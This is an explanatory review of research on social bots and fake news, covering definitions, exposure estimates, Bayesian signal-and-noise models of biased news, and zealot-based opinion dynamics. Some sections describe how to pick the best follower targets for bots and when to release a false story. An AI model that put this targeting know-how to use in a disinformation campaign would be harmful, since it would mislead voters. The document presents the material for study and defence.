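# Social bots, fake news and the formation of beliefs: models and evidence

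## What social bots and fake news are

A social bot is a social media account that poses as an ordinary person but is run partly or wholly by software. Fake news, in the broad sense, means false or misleading claims presented as news. People usually worry that someone will use thousands of bots to spread a false story, that voters will believe it, and that this will change the result of an election. Some researchers build mathematical models and simulations of how opinions spread to study what bots could do. Others count real bots, trace their posts and survey the people who saw them.

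Worry about social bots and fake news took hold in 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018), a typology for researchers and legislators, recounts how studies soon reported automated accounts on Twitter (now X) before both votes. The news site BuzzFeed reported that the most popular false stories of the American campaign were shared more on Facebook than the most popular mainstream ones, and several commentators concluded that Trump would not have won without them. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) describes this claim without endorsing or rejecting it. In 2017 Congress called Facebook and Twitter to testify about foreign manipulation, including by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff wrote under invented identities.

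Political bots had already been in use for several years by then. During a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, someone used a small network of automated accounts to smear a candidate on Twitter. A year later in Russia, bots flooded the hashtags activists were using to discuss the presidential election.

### Bots, sockpuppets, cyborgs and open bots

The word "bot" has several unrelated meanings, and confusing them still leads to misleading statistics. It can mean a crawler, a program that search engines use to download web pages in bulk. Security researchers use it for a computer that malware has taken over and a stranger controls remotely. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, the popular claim that bots generate more than half of all web traffic comes from counting crawlers and similar programs, which don't interact with anyone on social networks.

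Researchers disagree about which social media accounts count as social bots. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) reviewed 103 papers in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* and found that some applied the term to any account that posts automatically, others only to accounts that mimic humans, and others only to accounts run with hostile intent. They propose classifying accounts separately by how closely they imitate a person and whether their makers intend harm. In their view, a bot is social if it imitates a person. This excludes a spam bot that posts near-identical advertisements but includes a customer-service chatbot with a convincing human manner. Comic Twitter bots are harder to classify because they write jokes much as a person would but often state in their profiles that they are bots.

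People run many fake accounts by hand. Gorwa and Guilbeault suggest calling these invented identities "sockpuppets". When a government or its contractors run sockpuppets in numbers for political ends, journalists usually call them trolls. Journalists also tend to use "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably, and in Poland, according to Gorwa and Guilbeault, people generally use either word for manipulation whether or not it involves software. Researchers confuse the terms too. In a 2017 experiment by the political scientist Kevin Munger, the "bots" were accounts that Munger ran by hand. The confusion matters because the remedies differ. A platform that restricts the software connections through which bots post will stop many bots but not paid writers. Since operators can combine both methods, it often makes sense to study the whole deceptive online network, meaning a group of coordinated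 accounts that hides who runs it, whether people or programs operate the accounts.

Cyborgs are accounts that a person and a program share. There is no agreed level of automation that makes an account a cyborg. A broadcaster's account may post headlines automatically all day while an editor checks it occasionally, and an ordinary user may schedule a week of posts in one evening. In the 2017 British general election, some people volunteered their real profiles to campaigners for automated political messaging. Any count of bots therefore depends on how much automation an account must have to be included.

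Many automated accounts are openly automated. They correct vandalism on Wikipedia, post earthquake warnings or pass on the weather. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,389 accounts on Reddit, a site of topic-based forums, that users had recognized as bots and rated by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". They sorted these into 18 types, from moderators to gaming bots. They left AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, out of most of their analyses because it was so active, with more than 600 million comments since 2015. The sample leans towards helpful bots, since covert bots may delete their accounts before they collect the ten votes that the researchers required. Still, the study shows that a platform can have a lot of automation that deceives nobody, so the amount of automated activity does not measure manipulation.

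A social bot can do most of what an ordinary user can. It can write, copy, reshare and like posts, follow people and send them friend requests. It can also reply, often by answering every post that contains a certain keyword with the same stock sentence. In 2018, Gorwa and Guilbeault described most social bots as scripts that were incapable of conversation, but accounts run by language models (programs that generate fluent text) can now hold one.

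A single social bot achieves little, but an operator with a thousand of them can coordinate them to make a fringe opinion look like a popular movement. Researchers call this astroturfing, after the artificial grass. The operator can also bury a discussion under irrelevant posts, as bots did to Twitter conversations about the war in Syria. Because platforms use likes and shares to predict what will interest people, a burst of automated likes may also lead the ranking software to show a post more widely. Amplification is the extra spread a post gains because certain accounts share it.

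### Fake news, misinformation and disinformation

Allcott and Gentzkow define fake news as news articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false" and could mislead readers. Their definition excludes honest reporting errors, rumours that don't come from a news article, conspiracy theories, satire that nobody would take for fact, false statements by politicians, and slanted reports that are not outright false. It includes one of the best-known false stories of 2016, which claimed that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. The site that published the story described itself on a separate page as a fantasy news website, but the article carried no such notice, and Facebook users shared it more than a million times.

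Lazer, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *The science of fake news*, define fake news by its publisher, an outlet that looks like a news organization but has none of the editorial checks. This spares researchers from judging every story, so many studies count links to low-credibility sources, meaning websites or accounts that have repeatedly published false claims. When Allcott and Gentzkow drew a random sample of articles from 65 fake news sites, they classed just under 55 percent as false. A count of links to such sites will therefore include many true stories, and it will miss falsehoods published elsewhere. A mathematical model of elections uses the term in a narrower technical sense, for a bias in the information that reaches voters.

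The phrase "fake news" has also become politically charged. Data & Society's *Dead Reckoning* (2018) describes how the Trump administration used it against outlets such as *The New York Times* and CNN. In *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) reject the phrase as inadequate and classify material by truth and intent. They call false news misinformation when people share it without meaning harm, and disinformation when people share it to cause harm.

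The European Commission's page on *online disinformation* makes nearly the same distinction, but also counts an intention to deceive or to make money. More than a hundred of the fake news sites of 2016 belonged to teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles, who wrote stories in favour of both candidates and earned tens of thousands of dollars from advertising. By the Commission's definition they spread disinformation, but this is much less clear if the test is a wish to do harm. Outsiders often cannot establish intent, as the European Digital Media Observatory acknowledges in *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024). A story can also change from disinformation to misinformation when a reader who believes it passes it on.

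Modellers usually use "misinformation" in yet another sense, to mean how far a population's opinions lie, on average, from the truth.

### From a post to a vote

For a bot to change an election, several things have to happen in order. The bot posts something, and other accounts reshare it. The post appears on people's screens, which researchers call exposure. The post's reach is the number of people exposed to it at least once. Some of those people believe it, and some of the believers vote differently than they otherwise would have.

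Suppose that a false story about a candidate collects 50,000 shares. Bots account for 48,000 of them, and only other bots follow those bots. The 2,000 human shares put the story on screens 100,000 times, but the sharers have many followers in common, so it reaches 40,000 people. Of these, 4,000 believe it, but 3,900 of the believers already planned to vote against the candidate, and ten of the other 100 change their vote. Suppose a second story collects only 500 shares, but one comes from a local radio host with 200,000 followers, many of them undecided. The second story could easily change more votes than the first, with a hundredth of the shares.

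A survey would also give a misleading picture of the first story's effect. People who saw the story would be far more hostile to the candidate than people who did not, but most of that hostility came first and was the reason their friends shared such stories with them. Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, here prior political views, affects both exposure and belief and so produces a link between them.

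Allcott and Gentzkow estimated how much fake news Americans saw and remembered before the 2016 election. They collected 156 false stories from the three months before the vote, which had been shared a total of 38 million times on Facebook. Published ratios for other kinds of content ranged from 3 to 14 visits or views per share, and they took 20 as a generous upper bound. That gives 760 million visits, or about three per American adult. They then asked 1,208 people whether they remembered particular headlines from the campaign. About 15 percent recalled the average fake headline, but about 14 percent recalled headlines that the two economists had invented for the survey. About 8 percent said they had seen and believed the average headline of either kind. Nearly all of the apparent memory was therefore false, and after subtracting it, Allcott and Gentzkow estimated that the average adult saw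 and remembered roughly one of the stories.

The last step of the calculation, from reading fake stories to changing votes, uses a figure from research on television in place of a direct measurement. In that research, one extra campaign advertisement shifts vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake story persuades about as well as an advertisement, the collected stories moved the result by hundredths of a percentage point, far less than Trump's margin in the decisive states. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. It could be too low, since a reader who really believed that the Pope had endorsed Trump would have learned something much more surprising than any advertisement contains, and people who saw a headline in their feed but never clicked are left out. But it also counts readers who did not believe the story and readers who were going to vote for Trump anyway, which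 would make it too high. I trust the early steps more than the last one, but it is still hard to get from 38 million shares to a large effect without assuming that these stories were unusually persuasive.

### What a model of belief can show

A model of belief formation is a set of explicit rules for how people change their minds, whose consequences a researcher works out. In a very simple model, a person's confidence in a claim is a number from 0 to 100, starting at 50, and each post supporting the claim moves it a tenth of the remaining distance towards 100. The first post raises it to 55, the second to 59.5, and the seventh to just over 76. If instead each post counts half as much as the one before, because people tire of hearing the same thing, no number of posts will raise it past 60.

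Each result follows correctly from its rules. A model shows what must happen if people behave in a certain way, and which assumption the conclusion depends on. Here the conclusion depends on how people respond to repetition, which has to be tested by experiment. Real models are more complex, and may simulate thousands of people who follow and influence one another (an agent-based model). But their results still depend on assumed rules, so they can't show whether actual voters behave that way or what happened in November 2016.

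Before turning to their data, Allcott and Gentzkow use a model to explain why there might be a market for fake news. In the model, consumers want to know the truth but also enjoy news that agrees with them, and they cannot always tell a careful outlet from a careless one. Accurate reporting costs money, and publishers who invest nothing in accuracy can still win readers, at least for a while. Their presence can leave voters worse informed and more suspicious of honest outlets. The model cannot show how many people read fake news or whether it changed their votes, so Allcott and Gentzkow look for evidence in surveys and web traffic.

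## Fake news as bias in a voter's information

In *How to model fake news*, Brody and Meier (2018) model voters who are trying to answer a question that has a right answer. The simple rule at the end of the previous section had no such answer, and each post moved a person's confidence by a set amount. The new model uses communication theory, the mathematics engineers use to recover a message from a noisy channel, and treats voters as receivers who make the best guess they can from unreliable news. These voters reason correctly, but a false story misleads them by distorting the information they reason from.

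### Signal, noise and Bayes' rule

Suppose that a country is about to hold a yes-or-no referendum. Let X be the better answer, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. Nobody knows X, but news about it keeps arriving, and by time t a voter has received a running total of

ξ_t = σXt + B_t

The first term is the signal, which grows at a constant rate σ, the information flow rate, if yes is the better answer and stays at zero if no is better. The second term is noise, meaning the rumours, guesses and misunderstandings that surround any public question. Brody and Meier model it as Brownian motion, a random path that is equally likely to go up or down at every moment and has typically strayed about √t from its starting point by time t. To turn news into numbers, the model needs only a score for how strongly each item points towards yes. The voter sees the total and can't tell how much of it is signal.

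A rational voter handles this with Bayes' rule, which revises a starting belief according to how well each possible answer explains the evidence. The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and positive values favour yes. In this model Bayes' rule comes down to one addition:

log-odds at time t = starting log-odds + σ(ξ_t − σt/2)

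The voter expects a total of about σt if yes is right and about zero if no is right. Belief in yes therefore rises when the total is above the halfway mark, σt/2, and falls when it is below.

The signal grows in proportion to time and the noise only with its square root, so a voter who waits long enough will learn the answer. With σ = 0.3, a value Brody and Meier use in their simulations, the signal takes about eleven units of time to match the typical size of the noise. If the vote is held at time 1, most voters are still close to guessing.

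### Why bias misleads and noise only delays

Fake news enters the model as a third term, F_t:

η_t = σXt + B_t + F_t

Brody and Meier define F_t as fake news if its expected value is not zero (E[F_t] ≠ 0), meaning that it pushes in one direction on average.

Suppose first that people spread false stories at random, half of them for yes and half for no. Their expected sum is zero, so they only add noise, which slows voters' learning. Voters still learn the truth eventually, but doubling the noise makes this take four times as long, as Brody (2022) points out in *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*.

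Now suppose that all the stories favour yes and keep coming, so that F_t grows at a rate μ. A voter who doesn't know about them can't tell this steady bias from a signal, and so uses η_t instead of ξ_t in Bayes' rule, which raises the log-odds of yes by exactly σF_t. If no is the right answer, the genuine evidence lowers the log-odds by σ²/2 per unit of time on average, while the false stories raise them by σμ. So if μ is greater than σ/2, the voter grows surer of the wrong answer the longer the campaign lasts.

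The definition does not require fake news to be false. Someone who leaked only accurate but damaging documents about one side would also create a bias if voters did not allow for the selection. The definition also excludes some stories that Allcott and Gentzkow would call fake news. For example, the Macedonian teenagers who wrote stories favoring each candidate in 2016 would have produced only noise if their stories had balanced exactly.

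### A worked example

Suppose that the right answer is no (X = 0), the voter starts at 50 percent, σ = 0.3, and the noise sums to zero by time 1. The total is then 0 and the halfway mark is 0.15, so the log-odds are 0.3 × (0 − 0.15) = −0.045. The voter therefore gives yes a probability of about 48.9 percent, a slight lean towards the right answer.

If a false story in favour of yes appears at time 0.4 and gains strength at a rate μ = 0.5, it has 0.6 units of time to grow by time 1, so F = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The log-odds rise by σF = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, from −0.045 to +0.045, and belief in yes rises to about 51.1 percent, so the voter now leans towards the wrong answer. F equals what the signal would have added by time 1 if yes had been the better answer, so this voter has the same evidence as someone in a world where yes was better.

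The shift is small compared with the noise, whose standard deviation at time 1 is more than three times the size of the story. Noise alone could leave the belief anywhere from about 41 to 56 percent. Across random draws of the noise, yes ends up ahead in about 44 percent of cases without the story and 56 percent with it, so the story reverses the result in about 12 percent of cases. When Brody and Meier simulated one campaign with these parameters, the story moved unsuspecting voters by a little over two percentage points, which in that run was just enough to change the majority.

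### Three kinds of voter

The voter in the example did not know that fake news existed. Brody and Meier compare such voters with two other kinds. Fully informed voters know F_t exactly, so they subtract it and reason from what remains. In the example they would stay at 48.9 percent. Brody and Meier regard them as an idealization, since hardly anyone can spot every false item.

Other voters know that false stories are circulating but not which items are false or when they came out. These aware voters have the hardest task because they must separate three unknowns using a single total. They do know the statistical pattern of the fake news, including its direction, strength and how soon it tends to appear. They use the news so far to calculate the probability of each possible release time. For each release time, they subtract the story from the total and work out what they would then believe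 about X. They then average those beliefs, giving more weight to the more probable release times.

In the simulation, aware voters were too sceptical of yes before the false story came out, because they were already discounting for it. Afterwards they came close to the informed voters, largely because subtracting the expected amount of falsehood nearly cancels the actual amount. With the release times that Brody and Meier assumed, the expected amount by time 1 is about 0.34, and the actual amount was 0.3. A voter who simply subtracted 0.34 from the total in the worked example would arrive at 48.6 percent, close to the informed voter's 48.9.

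Brody and Meier conclude that voters who merely know fake news may be in circulation can remove most of its effect, but the aware voters in their model also know exactly how strong the stories are and how fast they fade. Brody and Meier report that modest errors about the release times did little harm in preliminary simulations. An error about the direction would do much more harm. A voter who wrongly expected the falsehoods to favour no would add 0.34 to the total and end up at about 53.7 percent, worse off than someone who had never heard of fake news. Brody concedes a similar point, that people who believe in a conspiracy theory expect to hear lies against it, and that this expectation shields them from the truth as well as it shields others from falsehood.

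### Repeated stories and the best time to release one

Real stories fade, so in a second set of simulations Brody and Meier let each false item gain strength, peak and die away. New items arrived at random, about ten per unit of time, and all favoured the same candidate. The candidate who would have lost without fake news won in about 30 percent of 100,000 runs. In the run they illustrated, nine false items turned a clear defeat into a narrow victory.

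The 30 percent figure follows fairly directly from the settings. The stories overlap, and by time 1 their combined strength averages about 0.77, more than twice what the genuine signal can add by then. A constant bias of that size would reverse a little over a quarter of the results on its own. Brody and Meier say that stronger or more frequent stories would raise the percentage as far as one likes. The figure therefore illustrates what persistence can do, but it can't be used to estimate how often fake news has reversed a real election.

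In the case of two candidates, Brody (2019), in *Modelling election dynamics and the impact of disinformation*, derived a formula that makes simulation unnecessary. If a candidate has a share p of today's support and the vote is a time T away, the candidate's chance of winning is

pN(d₊) + (1 − p)N(d₋), where d± = [log(p/(1 − p)) ± σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. Traders use nearly the same formula to price stock options. It gives a chance of winning that is further from 50 percent than the poll is. For example, Brody and Yuasa (2023), in *Three candidate election strategy*, calculate that a candidate with 55 percent support a week before the vote has a 99.8 percent chance of winning if σ = 0.5, and about 89 percent if σ = 1.2. Voters rarely change their minds without new information, so a leading candidate gains from saying little.

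Undetected fake news adds F_T/√T to both d₊ and d₋. Brody uses this to ask when someone with only one false story should release it. The story needs time to grow, but it will have faded by election day if it is released too early. The best time is 1/α before the vote, where α is the rate at which the story fades. With a vote in one year and α = 5, this is four-fifths of the way through the campaign. Brody reports that a story released then raises the chance of winning from 47.3 to 52.8 percent for a candidate with 49.5 percent support, although the formula gives about 51.7 percent with the stated parameters. Brody chose those parameters arbitrarily, and the result applies only to a story that voters never detect.

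### Many voters and several issues

The simple model treats the belief of one imaginary voter, whom Brody and Meier call a representative voter, as the vote share of a whole electorate. If every voter were 51.1 percent sure of yes and voted accordingly, yes would win all the votes, not 51.1 percent of them. The belief can be read as a vote share only if people start from different opinions, and the model doesn't describe those differences.

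Brody and Meier built a second model with a million separate voters and two candidates, A and B. Voters care about three traits: whether a candidate is liberal or conservative, is healthy, and has good character. For each candidate, each trait is a hidden quantity with its own stream of signal, noise and possibly fake news. Voters estimate all six quantities, multiply each estimate by how much they care about that trait, and vote for the candidate with the higher total.

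In the simulated election, candidate A is liberal, healthy and of good character, and candidate B is the opposite on all three. The preferences of 55 percent of voters centre on a liberal, healthy candidate of good character. The other 45 percent tend to want a conservative, healthy candidate and are largely indifferent to character. A voter at the centre of this second group would be torn even with perfect information, since A is healthy and B is conservative. These preferences favour A, who won comfortably on average over 1,000 simulated campaigns when voters could remove all the fake news. The false stories claimed that A was ill, dishonest and more conservative than A seemed, and that B was healthy, honest and more liberal. Among unaware voters, these stories made the race much closer. Aware voters again corrected for most of the bias.

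This version is closer to how a campaign works, because a false story targets a particular belief and matters only to voters who care about it. Brody and Meier note that search engines and social networks may hold enough data to estimate what individual users care about, which would let someone aim false stories at the voters most likely to switch. They chose the issues, the voters' preferences and the strength of the stories only for illustration.

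### Voters who hold to a false belief

The voters described so far began undecided. In 2022, Brody simulated voters who began by giving the wrong one of two options a probability of 99 percent and then received news favouring the right one at a rate of σ = 1. After two years, most had hardly changed their minds even though they followed Bayes' rule, so Brody calls them tenacious Bayesians.

The log-odds formula shows why. Someone who initially gives the truth a 1 percent probability has log-odds of about −4.6, and genuine evidence adds σ²/2 a year on average, which is 0.5 when σ = 1. At that rate, this person needs a little over nine years to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 20 percent needs under three. With σ = 0.3, the first person would need about a century.

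Brody uses this to question the conclusion, common in psychology, that people with opposing views who grow further apart after reading the same evidence are not reasoning as Bayesians. He simulated two people who each assigned 96 percent probability to a different wrong option out of five and then received identical news. The distance between their beliefs shrank on average, but with σ = 0.2 it tended to grow for some 40 years in about half of the runs. Brody does not claim that this explains all confirmation bias, only that real people are closer to Bayesian reasoners than psychologists often assume. The same result weakens the case that fake news changes people's minds. If true evidence has so little effect on people who are nearly certain, false evidence will have equally little, and fake news will mostly affect people near the middle or keep believers where they are.

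As a remedy, Brody suggests secretly increasing the noise that reaches people entrenched in a false belief, to make them less certain, and then slowly reducing it. In the simulations, quadrupling the noise gave them about a 15 percent chance of escaping the belief. But the noise is just as likely to push them further into it, and it would also unsettle people who were nearly certain of the truth. The remedy is hard to recommend as a defence of democracy because it works only if the public doesn't know about it.

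### Rival sources of news

Another simplification is that false stories reach voters through a single stream of news and go unanswered. Brody and Yuasa (2025), in *How fake news can turn against its spreader*, give voters two sources, one honest and one contaminated, with flow rates σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation ρ between their noise. They find that a falsehood can backfire with an unsuspecting voter who follows both if σ₂ is less than ρσ₁, that is, if the two sources tend to make the same mistakes and the honest one is sufficiently stronger.

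Suppose that σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. A false push of +1 in the weak source then lowers the voter's estimate of X by about 0.36. The voter attributes the high reading from the weak source to noise. Since the two sources usually share their noise, the voter infers that noise has inflated the strong source too, and that the true value is lower than the strong source suggests. Brody and Yuasa conclude that an honest campaign does better to send a clear, strong message than to focus on denials. They also acknowledge that no single source can set ρ, that ρ would be hard to estimate, and that none of this helps people who hear only the contaminated source.

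They describe a second way a falsehood can backfire, which requires at least three candidates on a left-right scale. A moderately right-wing party that exaggerates to pull voters rightwards may move them past its own position to a party further right. Their example is the British Conservatives, whose messages about migration before the 2024 election were followed by a shift of voters to Reform UK. They offer this as an anecdote, and a single election with many other causes can't show that the messages caused the shift.

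*A game of information* (Brody, 2026) treats the two sources as opponents who each choose how much information to send without knowing the other's choice. One of them may also add a hidden bias. If the honest side leads and the noise in the two sources is negatively correlated, its best strategy is to send nothing, while the dishonest side sends as much information and disinformation as it can. The honest side stays silent because it wants to win the election, and a leader does best when voters learn little. With positive correlation the solution is more complicated, and for some values the dishonest side should choose at random between sending nothing and sending the maximum. Only one side lies in this model. If both sides spread falsehoods of equal strength through one stream, the biases would cancel and leave extra noise, so a one-sided model will overstate the effect of a campaign in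 which both sides lie.

### Untested assumptions

The model assumes that voters follow Bayes' rule. Brody and Meier know that psychologists dispute this, but defend it as a reasonable approximation when people are processing uncertain news. There are two reasons for doubt. First, a careful Bayesian who saw a thousand accounts repeat one story would count it as roughly one piece of evidence, but people may not, and the model simply adds the strength the modeller has chosen for the story. Second, Brody mentions evidence that false information can influence even well-informed people, which would mean that the model's fully informed voters correct for fake news more completely than real people do. Brody (2025), an overview of the approach in *Mathematical Politics*, goes further and suggests that Bayes' rule fails for some pairs of questions. Asking people about one would then change their answer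 to the other, as campaigners for Brexit hoped when they talked about health service funding.

None of these papers fits the model to polls from an actual election, but Brody proposed a way to do so in 2019. The starting beliefs would come from current polls, voters' priorities from surveys, σ from the size of the swings in the polls, and the distribution of F_t from fact-checkers' data. In an even race, σ = 0.3 implies a typical change of about 7.5 percentage points over one unit of time.

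The last step is by far the hardest. Fact-checkers can count false stories, but the model also needs a measure of how far each one moves a voter, and getting that requires comparing people who saw the stories with people who didn't. Polls can't supply it, because a false story and a real reason to vote yes can produce identical evidence and an identical belief, as they did in the worked example. The truth doesn't come out later either, because voters never learn how the losing side would have governed. Finance is easier in this respect, since investors eventually learn what an asset paid. Brody reports that models of the same kind fitted market prices better than those of many investment banks, and with fewer parameters. This is evidence that the mathematics can describe how traders respond to news, but it doesn't establish the size of F_t in any election. Brody describes the whole field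 as still in its infancy.

The model also has no network, so voters receive news but never pass it on. In the simulations with a million voters, they all receive the same news and differ only in what they care about. Brody and Meier suggest giving different groups their own sources as a next step. *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (2024) describes a model with a network, in which posts spread from user to user and change opinions on the way. Its parameters were chosen to reproduce the sizes of real cascades (chains of resharing). The model matched most of the cascades in two data sets but did much worse on the very largest, and the simulated users ended up in two opposed camps. In Brody and Meier's model, a story spread by a thousand bots differs from a newspaper's story only in the strength the modeller gives it. The model leaves out users' influence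 on one another, through which bots might create that strength.

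## Bots as accounts that never change their opinion

Brody and Meier model the news but not the influence that people have on each other. Another family of models includes only that influence. In these models a bot is a stubborn agent, a participant who influences others but never changes opinion. Physicists, who worked out much of the mathematics, call them zealots. The description also fits a paid writer or a lifelong partisan, so most of what follows applies to them too.

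### Averaging other people's opinions

The usual starting point is a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Everyone holds an opinion between 0 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly in favour). In each round, everyone's new opinion is a weighted average of their own current opinion and other people's. The weights add up to 1 and measure how much attention a person gives to each of the others.

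Suppose A's opinion starts at 0 and B's at 1, and in each round both move to an average that gives a weight of 0.7 to their own view and 0.3 to the other's. After one round they are at 0.3 and 0.7, after two at 0.42 and 0.58, and they eventually agree on 0.5. If B gives A's view a weight of only 0.1, they agree on 0.75 instead, because B listens less and so moves less. A connected group that follows this rule normally reaches agreement, and the opinion it settles on depends on where people started, as Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto (2024) explain in *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks*.

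In a simple example, a bot posts 1 every round, whatever others post. Each round, A's new opinion is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.2 on the bot, 0.3 on B's opinion and 0.5 on A's own. B doesn't follow the bot, and puts 0.3 on A's opinion and 0.7 on B's own. If both start at 0, A is at 0.66 after ten rounds and B is at 0.53. After thirty rounds both are above 0.9, and they converge to 1. If A put only 0.02 on the bot and moved the other 0.18 to A's own opinion, the remaining distance to 1 would shrink by about 1 percent a round instead of 8 percent, but it would still approach zero. The same happens in a group of any size if every member follows the bot, either directly or through a chain of other people.

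Under this rule, one account can convert a whole country only because nothing pulls people the other way. The result doesn't show that a real account could do so. Fraiman and colleagues study a more general model in which people also hear from the media and may keep returning to an original view. As long as these outside influences have some weight, opinions settle into a stable pattern that doesn't depend on people's starting opinions and may fall well short of agreement.

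### A bot and a truthful source

The simplest outside influence is a truthful source, which in this model is just another stubborn agent. Let the truth be 0. A gives 0.2 to the bot at 1, 0.3 to B and 0.5 to A's own view, as before. B now gives 0.2 to the truthful source at 0, 0.3 to A and 0.5 to B's own view. Opinions have settled when another round of averaging leaves them unchanged, which means that

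A = 0.2 × 1 + 0.3B + 0.5A

B = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3A + 0.5B

The second line gives B = 0.6A. Putting that into the first gives A = 0.4 + 0.36A, so A settles at 0.625 and B at 0.375.

Leaving aside the weight A puts on its own view, 40 percent of A's opinion comes directly from the bot and 60 percent from B. B's opinion, in turn, comes 40 percent from the truthful source and 60 percent from A. Tracing these influences back to the bot and the source, 62.5 percent of A's opinion originates with the bot and 37.5 percent with the source.

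Now suppose B moves 0.1 of its weight from the source to A. B's equation becomes B = 0.8A, and A and B settle at about 0.77 and 0.62. B's opinion moves by 0.24, more than A's, even though A follows the bot and B never has. A's weights stay the same, but A's opinion still moves by 0.14 because A listens to B. A count of the bot's followers would miss its effect on B, because B is influenced only through A.

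### Zealots in the voter model

In the voter model, opinions are all or nothing. Everyone favours either yes or no, and at each step a randomly chosen person copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Left to itself, a finite population becomes unanimous sooner or later, but zealots on both sides make that impossible. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, worked out what happens instead when anyone may copy anyone. In the long run, the average division of opinion in the population matches the division among the zealots:

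average share for yes = zealots for yes / all zealots

With thirty zealots for yes and ten for no, the average share for yes is 75 percent, whether the population is a thousand or a million. The actual share fluctuates around this average by an amount that depends on the number of zealots, not on their proportion of the population. With ten zealots on each side, the share typically differs from 50 percent by about 11 percentage points, and with a hundred on each side by about 3.5 points. With one zealot on each side, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

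The formula implies that forty accounts could set the opinion of a nation, but only in the long run, which a large population takes far longer to reach. In a population of a million with 20 zealots, a person copies a zealot only once in every 50,000 times they copy anyone. If everyone copied one person a day, the average opinion would need about 95 years to move half the distance to its final value. The proportion of zealots therefore matters a great deal in an election campaign, because it determines how fast opinion moves.

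Fotouhi and Rabbat (2012), in *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics*, add mass media that nudge the whole population towards one opinion, and ask what fraction of the population must be opposing zealots to cancel the nudge. In a simple case, where people follow the media one time in a hundred and otherwise copy someone at random, the answer is about 1 percent.

The result also depends on the copying rule. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes versions of the model in which a population with few zealots spends most of its time near one of two opposed majorities. Above a critical level of zealotry, these two states merge into one, in which most persuadable people side with the larger group of zealots.

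### Which accounts are worth reaching

The simplest voter model treats everyone as equally easy to reach, which is far from true of a social network. Hunter and Zaman (2018) consider users' positions in the network in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*. In their model, users post noisy versions of their opinions that are accurate on average. Users also grow more stubborn with time, as psychologists have found people do, so each new post moves them less than the last.

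Hunter and Zaman prove that neither feature changes where opinions end up, as long as users don't stop listening too quickly. Someone whose opinion is the average of every post they have seen still listens enough. The final opinions depend only on the network, how often people communicate, which agents are stubborn, and what opinions those agents hold. The equations are the same as those for an electrical circuit, with opinions in place of voltages and stubborn agents in place of batteries. Growing stubbornness does make opinions settle more slowly, though. Hunter and Zaman's bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as long.

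They compare positions using harmonic influence centrality, which is the change in the average opinion of the persuadable users when one account switches from 0 to 1. In the example with A and B, the bot's centrality is 0.5, the average of 0.625 and 0.375. It rises to 0.69 after B shifts some trust from the source to A, even though the bot still has only A as a follower and posts no more than before.

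The best placement for a bot is the set of followers that moves average opinion most. A large network has too many possible sets to check, so Hunter and Zaman choose one target at a time, always taking the one that adds the most. Because a target adds less the later it is chosen, this method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible shift. They tested it on Twitter networks of tens of thousands of people discussing Brexit or the Gilets Jaunes (the French "yellow vest" protests). In their model, a few well-placed stubborn agents could noticeably move opinion in both networks, and the method beat several simpler ways of choosing targets. Hunter and Zaman intend it as a defence, for placing accounts that would undo a hostile campaign, but an attacker could use the same method.

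Attackers rarely know the full network of who follows whom, but follower and following counts are public. Vial and Subramanian (2019), in *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents*, show how to choose targets from these counts alone. The best targets have many followers and follow few accounts. Suppose one user has 10,000 followers and follows 2,000 accounts, while another has 1,000 followers and follows ten. If both start following a bot, it becomes one of 2,001 accounts the first user follows and one of eleven the second follows. Multiplying each share by the user's number of followers gives about 5 for the first user and 91 for the second, so the second is about 18 times as valuable a target.

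This calculation leaves out the difficulty of getting the user to follow the bot. Someone who follows only ten accounts has probably chosen them carefully, and may be especially unlikely to follow a stranger. Hunter and Zaman's method has the same gap, since it assumes that any user the bot targets will listen to it.

### Estimating the bots' effect on Twitter

Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, used Hunter and Zaman's model to estimate how actual bots had affected opinions. They calculated where opinions would settle with and without the bots in the network, and took the difference as the bots' effect. They did this for Twitter users who discussed the second US presidential debate of 2016, Brexit or the Gilets Jaunes.

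The calculation requires data on who follows whom, how often each account posts, which accounts are bots, and which people are stubborn and what they think. An algorithm labeled accounts as bots if they often retweeted others but were seldom retweeted themselves. To measure opinions, the researchers trained a neural network on tweets by users whose profiles declared a side, and it classified new tweets with 83 to 92 percent accuracy. They took each user's opinion to be the network's average score for that user's tweets, and treated anyone below 0.1 or above 0.9 as stubborn.

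The number of bots in a network was a poor guide to their estimated effect on opinion. In the debate network, the algorithm found 396 bots among about 78,000 users, or 0.5 percent. Removing them raised the average opinion of the persuadable users from 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 means support for Trump. The bots had apparently shifted opinion against Trump, even though pro-Trump bots outnumbered the others by 260 to 136. In the Gilets Jaunes network, 12 percent of about 40,000 users were bots, and they moved the average from 0.17 to 0.41, in favour of the protests. In the Brexit network, 5.6 percent of about 105,000 users were bots, and they made almost no difference.

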